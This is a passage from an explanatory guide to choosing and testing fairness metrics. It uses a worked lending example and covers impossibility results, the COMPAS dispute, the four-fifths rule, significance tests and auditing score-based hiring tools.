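|---|---|---|---|---|---|
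| Steady job | 510 of 600 | 255 of 300 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 0 points |
| No steady job | 190 of 400 | 245 of 700 | 68.4% | 56.3% | 12.1 points |

The average disparity, weighted by the number of applicants in each row, is 6.7 points. Employment accounts for much of the original disparity. The rest is entirely among people without steady jobs, so a judge would know to ask for a justification of the disparity in that group.

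Like demographic parity, the metric needs no outcome data, but it requires agreement on which factors are legitimate. A defendant can exploit the choice of factors. If the lender conditioned on its own score bands, everyone within a band would receive the same decision, so the metric would show no disparity. Even steady employment is a doubtful factor if employers in the area discriminate against B.

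### Individual and counterfactual fairness

Two other families of metric compare individuals. One, individual fairness, requires similar people to receive similar results. *On the (im)possibility of fairness* (Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian, 2016) gives a version with two tolerances, ε and ε′. If two people differ by no more than ε in what matters for the task, their results must differ by no more than ε′.

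If applicants are compared by repayment probability, the lender passes for any ε below 0.2, because its score bands are 0.2 apart and everyone within a band gets the same decision. But anyone who thinks the scores undervalue B will reject that measure of similarity. A legislature would have to define similarity between applicants separately for loans, jobs and bail before it could set a numerical legal threshold for individual fairness.

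*Fairness and Machine Fairness* explains that counterfactual fairness, which Kusner and colleagues proposed in 2017, requires that a decision would have been the same if the person had belonged to a different group. An auditor cannot calculate this metric from the lender's table alone, and would also need a causal model of how an applicant's schooling, income and address would have differed if the applicant had belonged to the other group. The metric is hard to enforce in court because two experts with different causal models could reach opposite conclusions from the same data.

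### Whether the outcome labels can be trusted

Much of the disagreement over metrics comes from a disagreement about data. Friedler and colleagues separate the quality that a decision-maker cares about from the record that stands in for it. A college may want applicants with perseverance, for example, but it sees only their answers to a survey. Friedler and colleagues then describe two opposed assumptions about the gap between quality and record:

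- "What you see is what you get": the record is essentially accurate, so a recorded difference between groups reflects a real one.
- "We're all equal": the groups do not differ in the underlying quality, so a recorded difference comes from biased measurement or unequal treatment.

If the records show a difference between groups, the assumptions that the groups are truly equal and that the records are accurate cannot both be true. Yeom and Tschantz work out which metric suits each assumption. They define a model as amplifying disparity if the gap between groups in its decisions is larger than the gap in true quality. If the groups are truly equal, only demographic parity rules out amplification. If the records are accurate, equalized odds rules it out and still allows a perfect model. Predictive parity doesn't rule it out under either assumption.

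Yeom and Tschantz doubt that either extreme is often true, so they propose a test for the cases in between. An auditor estimates α, the fraction of the recorded gap that is real, and allows a gap in decisions of at most α times the recorded gap. The lender's records show a 10-point gap in repayment, so its approval gap could be at most 10 points if the whole difference is real, 5 if half is, and zero if none is. Its actual approval gap is 20 points, so the lender fails the test for every value of α.

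The lender gets that result even though its scores are calibrated and its cutoff is the same for everyone. The gap doubles because the lender has to turn imperfect scores into yes-or-no decisions, and its cutoff falls where the two groups' scores differ most. Yeom and Tschantz treat a failed test as a reason to investigate, and an investigation of this lender might find no more serious cause for the gap.

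The reliability of the labels depends on who produced them. Crime records, for example, show arrests rather than offences. Corbett-Davies and Goel note that police often arrest Black and white people at different rates for the same offence, especially for minor drug use. Some researchers therefore predict only arrests for violent crime, where they expect less distortion. *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (Hellman, 2020) notes that the Supreme Court faced the same problem in *Craig v. Boren* (1976). Oklahoma had used drunk-driving arrest figures to defend a higher drinking age for men. Justice Brennan doubted the figures because police might arrest reckless young men while reckless young women were "chivalrously escorted home".

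Repayment is easier to record than crime, since a lender sees every missed payment, but the record can still mislead. Suppose B's borrowers used to pay higher interest, and because of this 100 of B's refused applicants are marked as defaulters in the data, though they would have repaid on A's terms. B's true repayment rate would then be 70%, the same as A's. Its true-positive rate would be 390 out of 700, or 55.7%, but an auditor who relied on the data would report 65.0%. The selection rate would be 50% either way.

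Adjusting the data to remove a recorded difference between groups does not guarantee a fair result. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) describes a hiring study in which Sariola and colleagues resampled the data so that both groups had the same base rate. The model then seemed to reach parity on the usual measures, but a disparity of about 10% remained when the researchers checked it against data from an audit study, an experiment that sends employers matched applications.

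### What unequal error rates show

Even if every label is accurate, people disagree about whether unequal error rates are unfair. The dispute became prominent in 2016, when the news organization ProPublica examined COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. ProPublica found that COMPAS wrongly flagged Black defendants as likely to reoffend (a false positive) at almost twice the rate of white defendants. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, answered that a given score meant the same chance of reoffending for both groups. An imperfect tool generally cannot meet both standards when base rates differ, so courts had to decide which mattered more.

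Hellman argues that Northpointe's standard is about what to believe, while fairness is mostly about what to do. A judge can use an accurate score to estimate how likely something is, but the right decision also depends on how harmful a mistake would be. In one of her examples, a doctor recommends rabies shots for a baby after a bat gets into the house. The doctor thinks infection is very unlikely but recommends the shots because untreated rabies is fatal.

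Any decision rule reflects a judgment about how bad one kind of error is relative to the other. Criminal courts require proof beyond reasonable doubt because, in William Blackstone's phrase, it is better that ten guilty people escape than that one innocent suffer. If a court applied that standard to white defendants but convicted Black defendants on the balance of probabilities, people would call it discrimination. Hellman points out that the court would also convict more innocent people for each guilty person it acquitted among Black defendants than among white defendants. She therefore proposes comparing the ratio of the false-positive rate to the false-negative rate across groups.

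The lender does badly on this measure. In A, its false-positive rate is 43.3% and its false-negative rate is 18.6%, a ratio of 2.3. In B, the rates are 27.5% and 35.0%, a ratio of 0.8. The lender seems to approve doubtful applicants in A and reject them in B.

The lender uses one cutoff for everyone, and the error rates differ because more of B's applicants fall into the lower bands. The core of Corbett-Davies and Goel's objection is that this difference does not show discrimination. In their view, discrimination means applying different standards to people near the cutoff, whereas an error rate averages over everyone, including people far from it. Economists call this the problem of infra-marginality.

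Corbett-Davies and Goel show the same effect in the Broward County data. Police rearrested 21% of Black defendants and 12% of white defendants for violent offences, so a single cutoff on accurate scores would produce unequal false-positive rates. The model ranked people by risk about equally well in both groups, which suggests that the difference did not come from poorer information about Black defendants. The researchers then made Black defendants' scores less precise by averaging high and low risks together. With the cutoff fixed at a 25% risk, the false-positive rates became equal only when those scores were barely better than chance. A rule requiring equal false-positive rates could therefore favour a worse model.

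Hellman concedes that unequal error ratios do not prove a double standard, but argues that they give an institution two reasons to look more closely. The base rates may come from biased records, or they may be accurate but result from earlier injustice. If a city gave Black children worse schools and a model now counts their lack of education against them, the model compounds the original wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a related view from Lazar and Stone, who call a model unfair if it is less accurate for a disadvantaged group and its owner could improve that accuracy without making predictions for the advantaged group unreasonably worse.

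Corbett-Davies and Goel are right that one standard can produce very unequal errors, as the lender's figures show. But their defence of a single cutoff works only if the scores are the best available estimates and the labels are sound, and their own redlining example shows how badly it can fail otherwise. A gap in error rates is therefore a good reason to check the data, for example by measuring how well the scores rank people within each group. A randomly chosen repayer scores higher than a randomly chosen defaulter 76% of the time in A and 74% in B, counting ties as half, so poorer information about B probably explains only a small part of the 16-point gap in true-positive rates.

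Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues (2023) extended the criticism in a longer paper with the same title. They consider a college that values both academic preparation and diversity, and prove that under several popular fairness definitions it would almost always admit a less prepared and less diverse class than if it had pursued those two aims directly. They add that the spirit of the argument also applies to rules that tolerate a small gap, such as fairness thresholds. They cite a 2019 Idaho bill, which never passed, that would have required pretrial risk tools to have equal error rates across groups.

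A defender of thresholds can reply that institutions often can't pursue diversity directly. In 2023, as Corbett-Davies and colleagues acknowledge, the Supreme Court barred colleges from explicitly considering race in admissions. An outside regulator can also check a ratio more easily than it can tell whether an institution is sincerely pursuing diversity.

### How to choose

No metric suits every decision, but three questions narrow the choice.

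1. Who suffers from each kind of error? If the main harm falls on people who wrongly miss out on a loan or a job, compare true-positive rates. If the model flags people for detention or a fraud investigation, compare how often it flags the innocent. If both errors do serious harm, use equalized odds. The lender's wrong refusals cost creditworthy people a loan, which points to equal opportunity, though it should also watch how many borrowers it leads into default.
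2. Can the labels be trusted? If they depend heavily on the judgement of police or supervisors, error rates will carry the same bias, and selection rates are safer, perhaps within groups of comparable people. If the labels are partly reliable, the α test makes the assumption explicit. The lender has fairly good labels, provided that past borrowers in A and B received similar terms.
3. Is the good scarce? Corbett-Davies and colleagues contrast diabetes screening, which a health service could offer to everyone, with college places. When there is enough for all, a well-calibrated score and one cutoff can serve each person's interests. When places are limited, one applicant's gain is another's loss, so the institution has to decide openly how to share them, and selection rates show how it did. The lender can fund every loan it expects to be profitable, so it could find more creditworthy people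 in B without refusing anyone in A.

These answers favour a threshold on true-positive rates for the lender. It should still calculate the other metrics, because a single figure can hide a trade-off, as *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* warns. If its loans are mortgages, it also needs the impact ratio, because a claimant would start with that. The choice of metric makes a large practical difference. The lender needs to approve one more creditworthy applicant in B to reach 0.80 on true-positive rates, but it needs 60 more approvals to reach 0.80 on selection rates.

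## Check which metrics can hold together

The lender cannot hold its model to every metric at once if the rule demands exact equality. With base rates of 70% in A and 60% in B, no realistic model can equalize selection rates, error rates and precision at the same time. This limit is mathematical, so better engineering alone will not remove it. Most fairness thresholds tolerate some gap, however, and a model can sometimes meet several of them if the tolerances are wide enough for the difference in base rates.

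### Precision and error rates

*Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) gives an equation that relates a group's base rate to its precision and error rates. The equation comes from counting the four outcomes. Suppose a group has *N* applicants, and a share *p* of them would repay.

1. The number who would repay is *pN*. The model approves a share of them equal to the true-positive rate, so there are (true-positive rate) × *pN* true positives.
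2. The number who would default is (1 − *p*)*N*, so there are (false-positive rate) × (1 − *p*)*N* false positives.
3. Precision is the share of approved people who repay. For each true positive there are therefore (1 − precision) / precision false positives. At 80% precision this is 0.25, or one defaulter for every four repayers.
4. The number of false positives in step 2 must equal the number of true positives multiplied by the figure in step 3. Cancelling *N* and dividing by 1 − *p* gives:

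false-positive rate = [*p* / (1 − *p*)] × [(1 − precision) / precision] × true-positive rate

If two groups have the same precision and true-positive rate, only the first bracket can differ between them, and it depends entirely on the base rate. Suppose the lender had a model with 80% precision and an 80% true-positive rate in both groups.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay | 700 | 600 |
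| True positives, at a true-positive rate of 80% | 560 | 480 |
| False positives, at a precision of 80% | 140 | 120 |
| Would default | 300 | 400 |
| False-positive rate | 46.7% | 30.0% |

Group A has more true positives, so at the same precision it also has more false positives. It has fewer defaulters, so those false positives are a larger share of its defaulters. The same would happen if a loan officer made every decision.

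Equal base rates and a perfect model are the usually cited exceptions to this conflict. *The Pokémon Theorem* (Smola and Smola, 2026) states the exceptions more exactly, and they include any yes-or-no rule with no false positives, even one that misses many good applicants. If some applicants in each group were certain to repay, the lender could approve only them, which would give 100% precision and a false-positive rate of zero in both groups. It could then adjust how many it approved in each group until the true-positive rates matched. However, all four of the lender's score bands carry some risk of default.

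### Calibrated scores

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores, before any cutoff turns them into decisions. They considered three conditions:

- Calibration: in each group, 70% of the people who score 0.7 repay, and likewise for every other score.
- Balance for the positive class: people who would repay have the same average score in both groups.
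- Balance for the negative class: people who would default have the same average score in both groups.

A score can meet all three only if the groups have equal base rates or the score predicts every outcome perfectly.

The proof is short enough to work through with the lender's numbers. If a score is calibrated, the scores in a group add up to the number of people in it who repay, which is 700 in A and 600 in B. Let *x* be the average score of defaulters and *y* the average score of repayers. The balance conditions require *x* and *y* to be the same in both groups, so:

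300*x* + 700*y* = 700 (group A)

400*x* + 600*y* = 600 (group B)

The only solution is *x* = 0 and *y* = 1. Every defaulter must score 0 and every repayer must score 1, which is perfect prediction. If the base rates were equal, the two equations would be identical, and many pairs of *x* and *y* would satisfy them.

The lender's scores are calibrated, so they cannot also satisfy balance. On average, applicants in A score higher than those in B, both among repayers (0.757 against 0.670) and among defaulters (0.567 against 0.495).

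Equal base rates make the three conditions compatible but do not ensure that a score meets them. The simplest score that meets them gives everyone the same number, which is useless for deciding who gets a loan. The theorem applies to any method of scoring, including human judgement and models that use group membership. Kleinberg and colleagues conclude that outside the two exceptions, someone can reasonably criticise any set of risk scores as biased, but they do not say which condition to give up.

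### Demographic parity and equalized odds

A group's selection rate combines the approvals of its repayers and its defaulters:

selection rate = *p* × true-positive rate + (1 − *p*) × false-positive rate

Under equalized odds, both error rates are the same in A and B. Subtracting one group's equation from the other's then leaves:

gap in selection rates = gap in base rates × (true-positive rate − false-positive rate)

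Demographic parity requires the left side to be zero. If the base rates differ, the true-positive rate must therefore equal the false-positive rate, so the lender approves people who would default as often as people who would repay, and does no better than a lottery at telling them apart. If the lender approved 80% of repayers and 30% of defaulters in each group, it would approve 65% of A and 60% of B.

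*Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak, 2026) gives an example with a wider gap. A bank uses a model to pick out mortgage applications for closer study. A third of the 6,000 experienced workers who apply would repay on time, compared with 10% of the 2,000 younger workers. The bank wants to pick 30% of each group and find 70% of those in each who would repay on time. It can do both only if it also picks 25.6% of the younger workers who would not repay on time, compared with 10% of the experienced workers who would not.

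### Demographic parity and predictive parity

Whether these two metrics conflict depends on how strictly one defines predictive parity. If it covers only approved applicants, as in the formula for precision, a yes-or-no rule can satisfy both. The lender could approve 600 people in each group with an expected precision of 73.3%. In B it would approve all 200 people in the top band, all 300 in the second and 100 from the third. It could match that precision in A by approving the same number from each band, but it would then refuse 200 of A's strongest applicants while lending to 100 who have an even chance of default.

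Some researchers define predictive parity more strictly. *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* (2026), for example, also requires that the share of refused applicants who would have repaid be the same in each group. Under that definition, predictive parity and equal selection rates cannot both hold when base rates differ. A group's base rate is the average of the repayment rates among its approved and refused applicants, weighted by the size of each set, so if the selection rates and both repayment rates were equal across groups, the base rates would be equal too. The example above does not meet the stricter definition, because 65% of the people refused in A would have repaid, compared with 40% in B.

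*A Unified View of Group Fairness Tradeoffs Using Partial Information Decomposition* (2024) connects the two conflicts. If a model satisfies equalized odds, its departures from demographic parity and from the stricter predictive parity, both measured as amounts of information, add up to a fixed total. Reducing one therefore increases the other by the same amount. The total depends on how much group membership reveals about the outcome.

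Conflicts like these leave few combinations of metrics that can hold together. *Maximal Fairness* (2023) considers seven common metrics and finds twelve sets that can be satisfied but become impossible to satisfy if any of the other metrics is added. Seven sets contain two metrics and five contain three.

### The COMPAS dispute

Researchers studying educational and employment tests had found such conflicts by the 1970s, but the dispute over COMPAS made the subject widely known. In May 2016, ProPublica's *Machine Bias* reported that COMPAS made mistakes about Black and white defendants at roughly the same overall rate, but of different kinds. Black defendants had the higher false-positive rate, as described earlier. Among people who reoffended, COMPAS had labelled Black defendants low risk only about half as often as white defendants.

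Northpointe replied in July by showing that, among defendants labeled high-risk, about the same share of each group had gone on to reoffend, which is predictive parity. Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp also defended the tool in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*. They found the scores well calibrated and argued that ProPublica had relied on faulty statistics and had not shown racial bias.

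COMPAS gives each defendant a risk score from 1 to 10. Chouldechova reanalysed ProPublica's data on 3,696 Black and 2,454 white defendants in Broward County. She found that the scores were roughly calibrated, and that the tool satisfied predictive parity if courts treated scores above 4, or above any higher cutoff, as high risk. But error rates differed between the two groups at every cutoff. Some critics had called ProPublica's cutoff of 4 too low and suggested 7, but the difference in error rates was still large at 7.

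Both sides could be right because the base rates differed. According to the records, 51% of the Black defendants and 39% of the white defendants had reoffended within two years. The first bracket in Chouldechova's equation is 1.04 for a base rate of 51% and 0.64 for 39%, so even with identical precision and true-positive rates, the tool's false-positive rate would have been 63% higher for Black defendants. Northpointe could not have removed the imbalance in errors without giving up predictive parity, unless it had eliminated false positives.

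The imbalance can still cause harm, even though it follows from the arithmetic. Chouldechova considers a simple policy that gives the maximum penalty to everyone labelled high risk and the minimum to everyone else. Among people who would not reoffend, the average difference in penalty between the groups is then the gap in false-positive rates multiplied by the difference between the two penalties. If the penalties were one year and three years, a 20-point gap would give Black defendants who would not reoffend nearly five extra months on average, even if the score satisfied predictive parity.

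The arithmetic also does not show that the base rates of 51% and 39% were sound, because they come from arrests, which depend on policing as well as conduct.

### What a tolerance changes

The theorems so far concern exact equality, but a threshold such as 0.80 allows a gap, which can make a large difference. The table compares the lender's present policy with two others. In the first, the lender approves 60 more people from B's third band. In the second, it approves only 200 people in each group, all from the top band.

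| | Present policy: A, B | 60 more loans in B: A, B | 200 loans in each: A, B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 70.0%, 50.0% | 70.0%, 56.0% | 20.0%, 20.0% |
| True-positive rate | 81.4%, 65.0% | 81.4%, 70.0% | 25.7%, 30.0% |
| False-positive rate | 43.3%, 27.5% | 43.3%, 35.0% | 6.7%, 5.0% |
| Precision | 81.4%, 78.0% | 81.4%, 75.0% | 90.0%, 90.0% |
| Smallest ratio (lower rate / higher rate) | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
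| Largest gap | 20.0 points | 14.0 points | 4.3 points |

With 60 more loans in B, the lender meets a threshold of 0.80 on all four rates, but it would have to treat the third band differently in A and B, which raises separate legal questions. If the rule instead allowed a gap of at most five percentage points, this policy would fail and the 200-loan policy would pass. But under the 200-loan policy, the lender refuses 940 people who would have repaid, compared with 340 at present. The gaps are small mainly because the lender approves so few people, so a regulator that looked only at the gaps would approve a policy that is worse for almost everyone.

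Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, studied in general how much room a tolerance creates. They began with false-positive rates, false-negative rates and overall accuracy. Suppose each may differ between the groups by at most γ, and the base rates differ by *d*. Out of all possible pairs of false-positive and false-negative rates for one group, the share that allows the other group to stay within the tolerance on all three metrics is:

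4γ / *d* − 4γ² / *d*²

This formula applies when *d* is at least twice γ.

| Gap in base rates | Tolerance of 1 point | Tolerance of 2 points | Tolerance of 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 36% | 64% | 100% |
| 20 points | 19% | 36% | 75% |
| 40 points | 10% | 19% | 44% |

Only the ratio of the tolerance to the base-rate gap matters, so doubling the gap has the same effect as halving the tolerance.

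These percentages are generous because accuracy is easy to combine with error rates. A model that is wrong about 25% of repayers and 25% of defaulters is 75% accurate in every group, whatever the base rates, but its precision varies with the base rate. When Bell and colleagues replaced accuracy with precision, they found no simple formula and had a computer count the workable combinations in steps of one percentage point. Across all pairs of base rates, the count rose from 3,640 with no tolerance to 199,314 with a tolerance of ten points. With a tolerance of five points, many combinations still worked for base rates up to about 20 points apart. More combinations worked when base rates were near 50%, so groups at 40% and 50% were easier to reconcile than groups at 10% and 20%.

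They then used five real data sets, covering Ukrainian school examinations, Portuguese students, Taiwanese borrowers, Bangladeshi diabetes patients and the American Community Survey. For each prediction task, they checked whether a given number of people could be selected so that false-positive rates, false-negative rates and precision were close across groups, without reducing overall precision. In the main test, they required 30% of the people selected to be false positives, to mimic an imperfect model. Of 32 combinations of a task and a characteristic such as sex or race, only three had no workable selection of any size.

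The level of the base rates matters as well as the gap between them. On the Ukrainian-language examination, base rates of 4.3% for women and 10.7% for men left no workable selection, though the gap was only 6.4 points. In the American travel-time data, base rates differed by race by up to 20.6 points, but they were closer to 50%, and a workable selection existed for any share of the people from 5% to 55%.

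This experiment is weaker evidence than it may seem from the result of 29 out of 32. The computer used people's true outcomes to choose them, so it showed only that a suitable group existed. A real model has to find those people from the information on file. Jiang and Dobriban (2025), in *Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics*, object that the method assumes a classifier can produce any set of decisions on the test data. Bell and colleagues leave open how to find a suitable model.

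Jiang and Dobriban start from a trained model instead. For each group, they work out which pairs of true-positive and false-positive rates are possible using different cutoffs on the model's scores, or random mixtures of cutoffs. They then search for the pairs that meet every tolerance with the fewest errors. On the COMPAS data and on American income data, they met approximate versions of demographic parity, equalized odds and predictive parity together. They changed few of the original model's decisions, and accuracy fell by little more than the unavoidable minimum. This is better evidence that a lender could meet several thresholds in practice, though the lender would need to know each person's group when making the decision.

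### How far tolerances can tighten

Approximate compatibility has limits. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that as the tolerances on their three conditions shrink towards zero, either the base rates must approach equality or the predictions must approach perfection. Smola and Smola give a limit for demographic parity and equalized odds that is easy to calculate. For a yes-or-no decision, in each group:

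true-positive rate − false-positive rate ≤ (gap in selection rates + larger gap in error rates) / gap in base rates

The left side measures how well the decisions separate repayers from defaulters. It is 0 for a lottery and 1 for a perfect model, and the lender's is about 0.38 in both groups. To keep that performance, the lender needs tolerances that total at least 3.8 points if base rates are 10 points apart, and at least 11.4 points if they are 30 points apart. With the 10-point gap, a rule that allowed one point on selection rates and one point on error rates would limit the left side to at most 0.20, about half its present value. Meeting these totals does not guarantee that the lender can keep its performance, because its scores may still be too weak to reach the necessary rates.

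A worked example in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) shows that equalizing error rates can widen the gap in precision when base rates differ. Two groups have base rates of 50% and 30%. A calibrated score with a single cutoff of 0.50 gives them similar precision, 73.1% and 68.5%, but false-positive rates 17 points apart, 26.7% and 9.3%. Lowering the second group's cutoff to 0.30 nearly equalizes the error rates, but by Chouldechova's equation that group's precision falls to about 54%, 19 points below the first group's.

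### Testing a rule before imposing it

A regulator or company that wants to impose several metrics should check that a usable model can satisfy them all. It needs each group's base rate, including its best estimate for people whose outcomes it never saw. Putting these rates and the proposed limits into the equations above will identify some impossible rules without any modelling. For rules that pass this check, it should follow Jiang and Dobriban and look at the rates that an actual model's scores can reach in each group. It should also set a minimum level of performance, because a lottery or a lender that approves almost nobody could otherwise meet the limits.

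If the check fails, the rule-maker can widen a tolerance, drop a metric or try to bring the base rates closer together. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) studies the last option using a model in which people respond to rewards and penalties. If complying is harder for one group, equal error rates and predictive parity can both hold only if the rewards or penalties also differ between groups. The lender might, for example, give B's borrowers a larger reward for repaying on time. Its decisions would then satisfy both metrics, but its loan terms would depend on group membership.

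Passing every metric on a list does not prove that a model is fair. Smola and Smola show that if the two groups' data differ at all, and people's characteristics can take infinitely many values, a model can satisfy any finite list of criteria and still violate one that is not on the list. They therefore recommend choosing criteria with the affected people in mind. A long checklist can use up the available tolerance on metrics that matter little in the case at hand.

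A rule that sets a single metric avoids requiring metrics that cannot hold together, but it leaves the others uncontrolled, and its drafters should say so. Bargh and colleagues criticise the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights for recommending demographic parity in its framework for assessing risk profiling without mentioning error rates. An agency could follow the framework and still wrongly flag innocent people in one group far more often than in another. Bargh and colleagues advise checking whether base rates differ before relying on demographic parity. The 2019 Idaho bill, by contrast, would have required equal error rates, which would have ruled out predictive parity for pretrial tools wherever recorded reoffending differed between groups.

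The lender has chosen a threshold of 0.80 for the ratio of true-positive rates. Approving two more people from B's third band would meet it, but the ratio would still be only 0.72 for selection rates and 0.64 for false-positive rates. The written policy should give those two figures and explain why the lender accepts them.

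## Set the number and measure against it

The lender has set a threshold of 0.80 for the ratio of true-positive rates. It took that number from a hiring guideline and has not yet checked how well it can measure the rates. The choice of a ratio can change the result, because a gap may look small as a ratio and large as a difference. Measurement can change it too, because a lender that has to guess which applicants belong to group B can get an impact ratio of 0.66 or 0.85 from the same decisions.

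### Ratio, difference or odds ratio

The table gives the gap between two selection rates in four ways. Raghavan and Kim use the second and fourth pairs in *Limitations of the “Four-Fifths Rule” and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness* to show how much a ratio depends on how selective the process is.

| Selection rates | Ratio of approvals | Ratio of refusals | Difference | Odds ratio |
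|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% and 50% | 0.71 | 1.67 | 20 points | 0.43 |
| 90% and 73% | 0.81 | 2.70 | 17 points | 0.30 |
| 60% and 58% | 0.97 | 1.05 | 2 points | 0.92 |
| 2% and 1.5% | 0.75 | 1.01 | 0.5 points | 0.75 |

The second pair meets a threshold of 0.80 on approvals, but the fourth does not. Raghavan and Kim doubt that the fourth is the greater threat to equal opportunity, since it affects far fewer people. But when places are scarce, a candidate may reasonably care that her group has three-quarters of the usual chance.

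Comparing refusal rates instead of approval rates can reverse the result. In *Jones v. City of Boston* (2014), about 1.3% of Black police officers and cadets failed a hair test for cocaine, compared with just under 0.3% of white ones. The ratio of pass rates was 0.99, but Black officers and cadets failed more than four times as often. The federal appeals court declined to treat the four-fifths rule as decisive.

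The odds ratio avoids this problem. A group's odds are its approvals divided by its refusals, which gives 2.33 for A and 1.00 for B, and a ratio of 0.43. If the lender counts refusals instead, the ratio is 2.33, the reciprocal of 0.43, so both versions describe the same gap. But people misread odds ratios. They may take 0.43 to mean that B has less than half of A's chance of a loan, when B has 71% of it. A threshold of 0.80 is also much stricter when applied to odds. With A at 70%, B would need a selection rate of about 65%, compared with 56% under the ordinary ratio.

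No formula can pick the threshold, but converting it into a number of people makes the choice clearer, and whoever sets the threshold should be willing to defend that number. At a ratio of 0.80, the lender would approve 65.1% of B's creditworthy applicants and 81.4% of A's, so it would still refuse B's nearly twice as often. About 98 of the 600 creditworthy applicants in B would go without loans that they would have received at A's approval rate. At a ratio of 0.90, about 49 would.

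### Statistical significance

None of these measures takes account of luck. A significance test asks how often a gap at least this wide would arise if both groups really had the same chance of approval. For two selection rates, the usual version is the two-proportion z-test:

*z* = (rate in A − rate in B) / √[*p*(1 − *p*)(1/*n*A + 1/*n*B)]

Here *p* is the selection rate for both groups together, and *n*A and *n*B are the numbers of applicants in groups A and B. By convention, a *z* above 1.96 is significant at the 5% level, because chance alone would produce a gap that wide less than 5% of the time.

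| Selection rates | Applicants per group | Impact ratio | *z* | How often chance would do this |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% and 50% | 1,000 | 0.71 | 9.1 | almost never |
| 70% and 50% | 20 | 0.71 | 1.3 | about 1 time in 5 |
| 60% and 58% | 10,000 | 0.97 | 2.9 | about 1 time in 250 |

The first two rows have the same ratio, but only the first is good evidence of a real difference. For samples as small as 20, statisticians prefer Fisher's exact test, which puts the chance in the second row at about one in three. In the third row, the gap is almost certainly real but only two points wide. For a given gap, *z* grows with the square root of the sample size, so a company with enough applicants will fail a significance test over differences that hardly matter, and a small company can treat a group badly for years without failing one.

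American courts therefore look at both size and significance, but they apply no fixed rule. In *Castaneda v. Partida* (1977), a case about grand juries in Texas, the Supreme Court said that a social scientist would doubt that a gap of more than two or three standard deviations arose by chance. The *z* statistic measures the gap in standard deviations. According to Raghavan and Kim, courts have used Fisher's exact test and the chi-squared test with cutoffs of 10%, 5% or 1%, and some also ask whether the gap matters in practice.

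The four-fifths rule can give false alarms when used by itself. *Modeling the behavior of the 4/5ths rule for determining adverse impact* (Roth, Bobko and Switzer, 2006) simulates employers that give a second test to applicants who pass the first. In one study, majority and minority candidates came from identical populations, so every violation was a false alarm. With 200 applicants, 12% of them from the minority, and selection rates of 10% or 30%, the rule gave a false alarm 10% to 35% of the time. Such a pool has only 24 minority applicants, so one or two hires can decide the result.

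A second study, using realistic differences in test scores between ethnic groups, found that employers who gave a cognitive ability test and then a structured interview violated the rule about 75% of the time. These violations are not due to chance, but they do not show whether the test is a valid measure of ability to do the job or an unfair barrier.

Roth and colleagues report that adding a significance test removed many of the false alarms. But the test can also miss real differences, which their first study could not show because it contained none. Suppose an employer with the same 200 applicants selects 30% of the majority and 15% of the minority. The impact ratio is 0.50, but *z* is only about 1.5, so an auditor who required significance would not flag the employer. With small samples, it is often impossible to tell whether a difference is real without more data.

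### How 0.80 spread through software

Despite these faults, 0.80 became a standard setting in fairness software. Watkins and colleagues trace step by step how the 1978 guideline became the formula they criticise. The formula leaves out the enforcement agencies, treats "evidence of" adverse impact as a finding of it, and applies to any yes-or-no decision about any two groups.

The toolkits they surveyed had at least 600,000 downloads by February 2022. One of them, Aequitas, passed any metric whose ratio was between 0.8 and 1.25, including false-positive rates, which are not in the guideline. The developers of another, Fairlearn, deliberately did not suggest a threshold. Watkins and colleagues found a data scientist who looked for a threshold in Fairlearn, found none, and took 80% from a rival toolkit.

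Wiśniewski and Biecek (2021) note that the four-fifths rule was written for selection rates and that its text has caveats. They still make 0.8 the default for five metrics in their program, *fairmodels*, because some margin is necessary and users can change it. The hypothetical lender would pass on precision (0.96) and overall accuracy (0.92), but fail on selection rates, true-positive rates and false-positive rates. A score of two out of five is hard to use because it gives every metric the same weight, whether or not the metric suits the decision.

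Raghavan and Kim object mainly to when developers apply the test. A court examines what a practice has already done to real applicants. A developer who builds the 0.80 ratio into a model designs it in advance to pass the test, and can do so without learning why the groups differ. Some hiring vendors remove whatever data contributes to a gap, rebuild the model and repeat until it passes. A model that selects people at random would also pass, though it would be useless to the employer. A developer could also improve the result by adding well-qualified members of one group to the test data, or avoid a statistically significant result by using less data.

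A simple number still has advantages. In *The Four-Fifths Rule for Assessing Adverse Impact*, Bobko and Roth (2004) grant that the rule is intuitive and easy to calculate, although they find many ambiguities in it. In 1978 the EEOC expected up to 80,000 investigations a year and needed a quick way to find the serious ones. Selection rates also avoid the problem of biased performance records. A company that expects someone to check the ratio has a reason to look for an equally accurate model with a smaller gap. These are good reasons to treat a ratio below 0.80 as a warning, but they do not justify treating a higher ratio as proof that a model is fair, or applying 0.80 to another metric without asking what it would mean there.

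### Scores without a cutoff

Many models produce a score or a ranking and leave the decision to someone else. An employer might interview people from the top of a list until it fills the job, so there is no single selection rate to compare. New York City faced this problem when it wrote the rules for Local Law 144. Its first draft compared the groups' mean scores, while its revised rule compares the share of each group that scores above the overall median (Filippi, Zannone and colleagues, 2023, *Local Law 144*).

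Filippi and colleagues, who work for the auditing company Holistic AI, criticise both methods and propose two others. Each calculates the impact ratio at every possible selection rate, from selecting almost nobody to selecting everybody. The first then averages these ratios, and the second calculates how often the ratio is at least 0.80. The two give very different answers for the hypothetical lender's scores, if the lender breaks ties within a score band at random.

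| Measure | Result for the lender |
|---|---|
| Ratio of mean scores | 0.86 |
| Ratio of shares at or above the median | 0.71 |
| Ratio of shares strictly above the median | 0.50 |
| Average impact ratio over all selection rates | 0.68 |
| Share of selection rates with a ratio of at least 0.80 | 0.29 |

The two median figures differ because 600 applicants have exactly the median score of 0.7. When a model produces few distinct scores, an auditor could choose between the two figures by deciding whether "above" the median includes scores equal to it.

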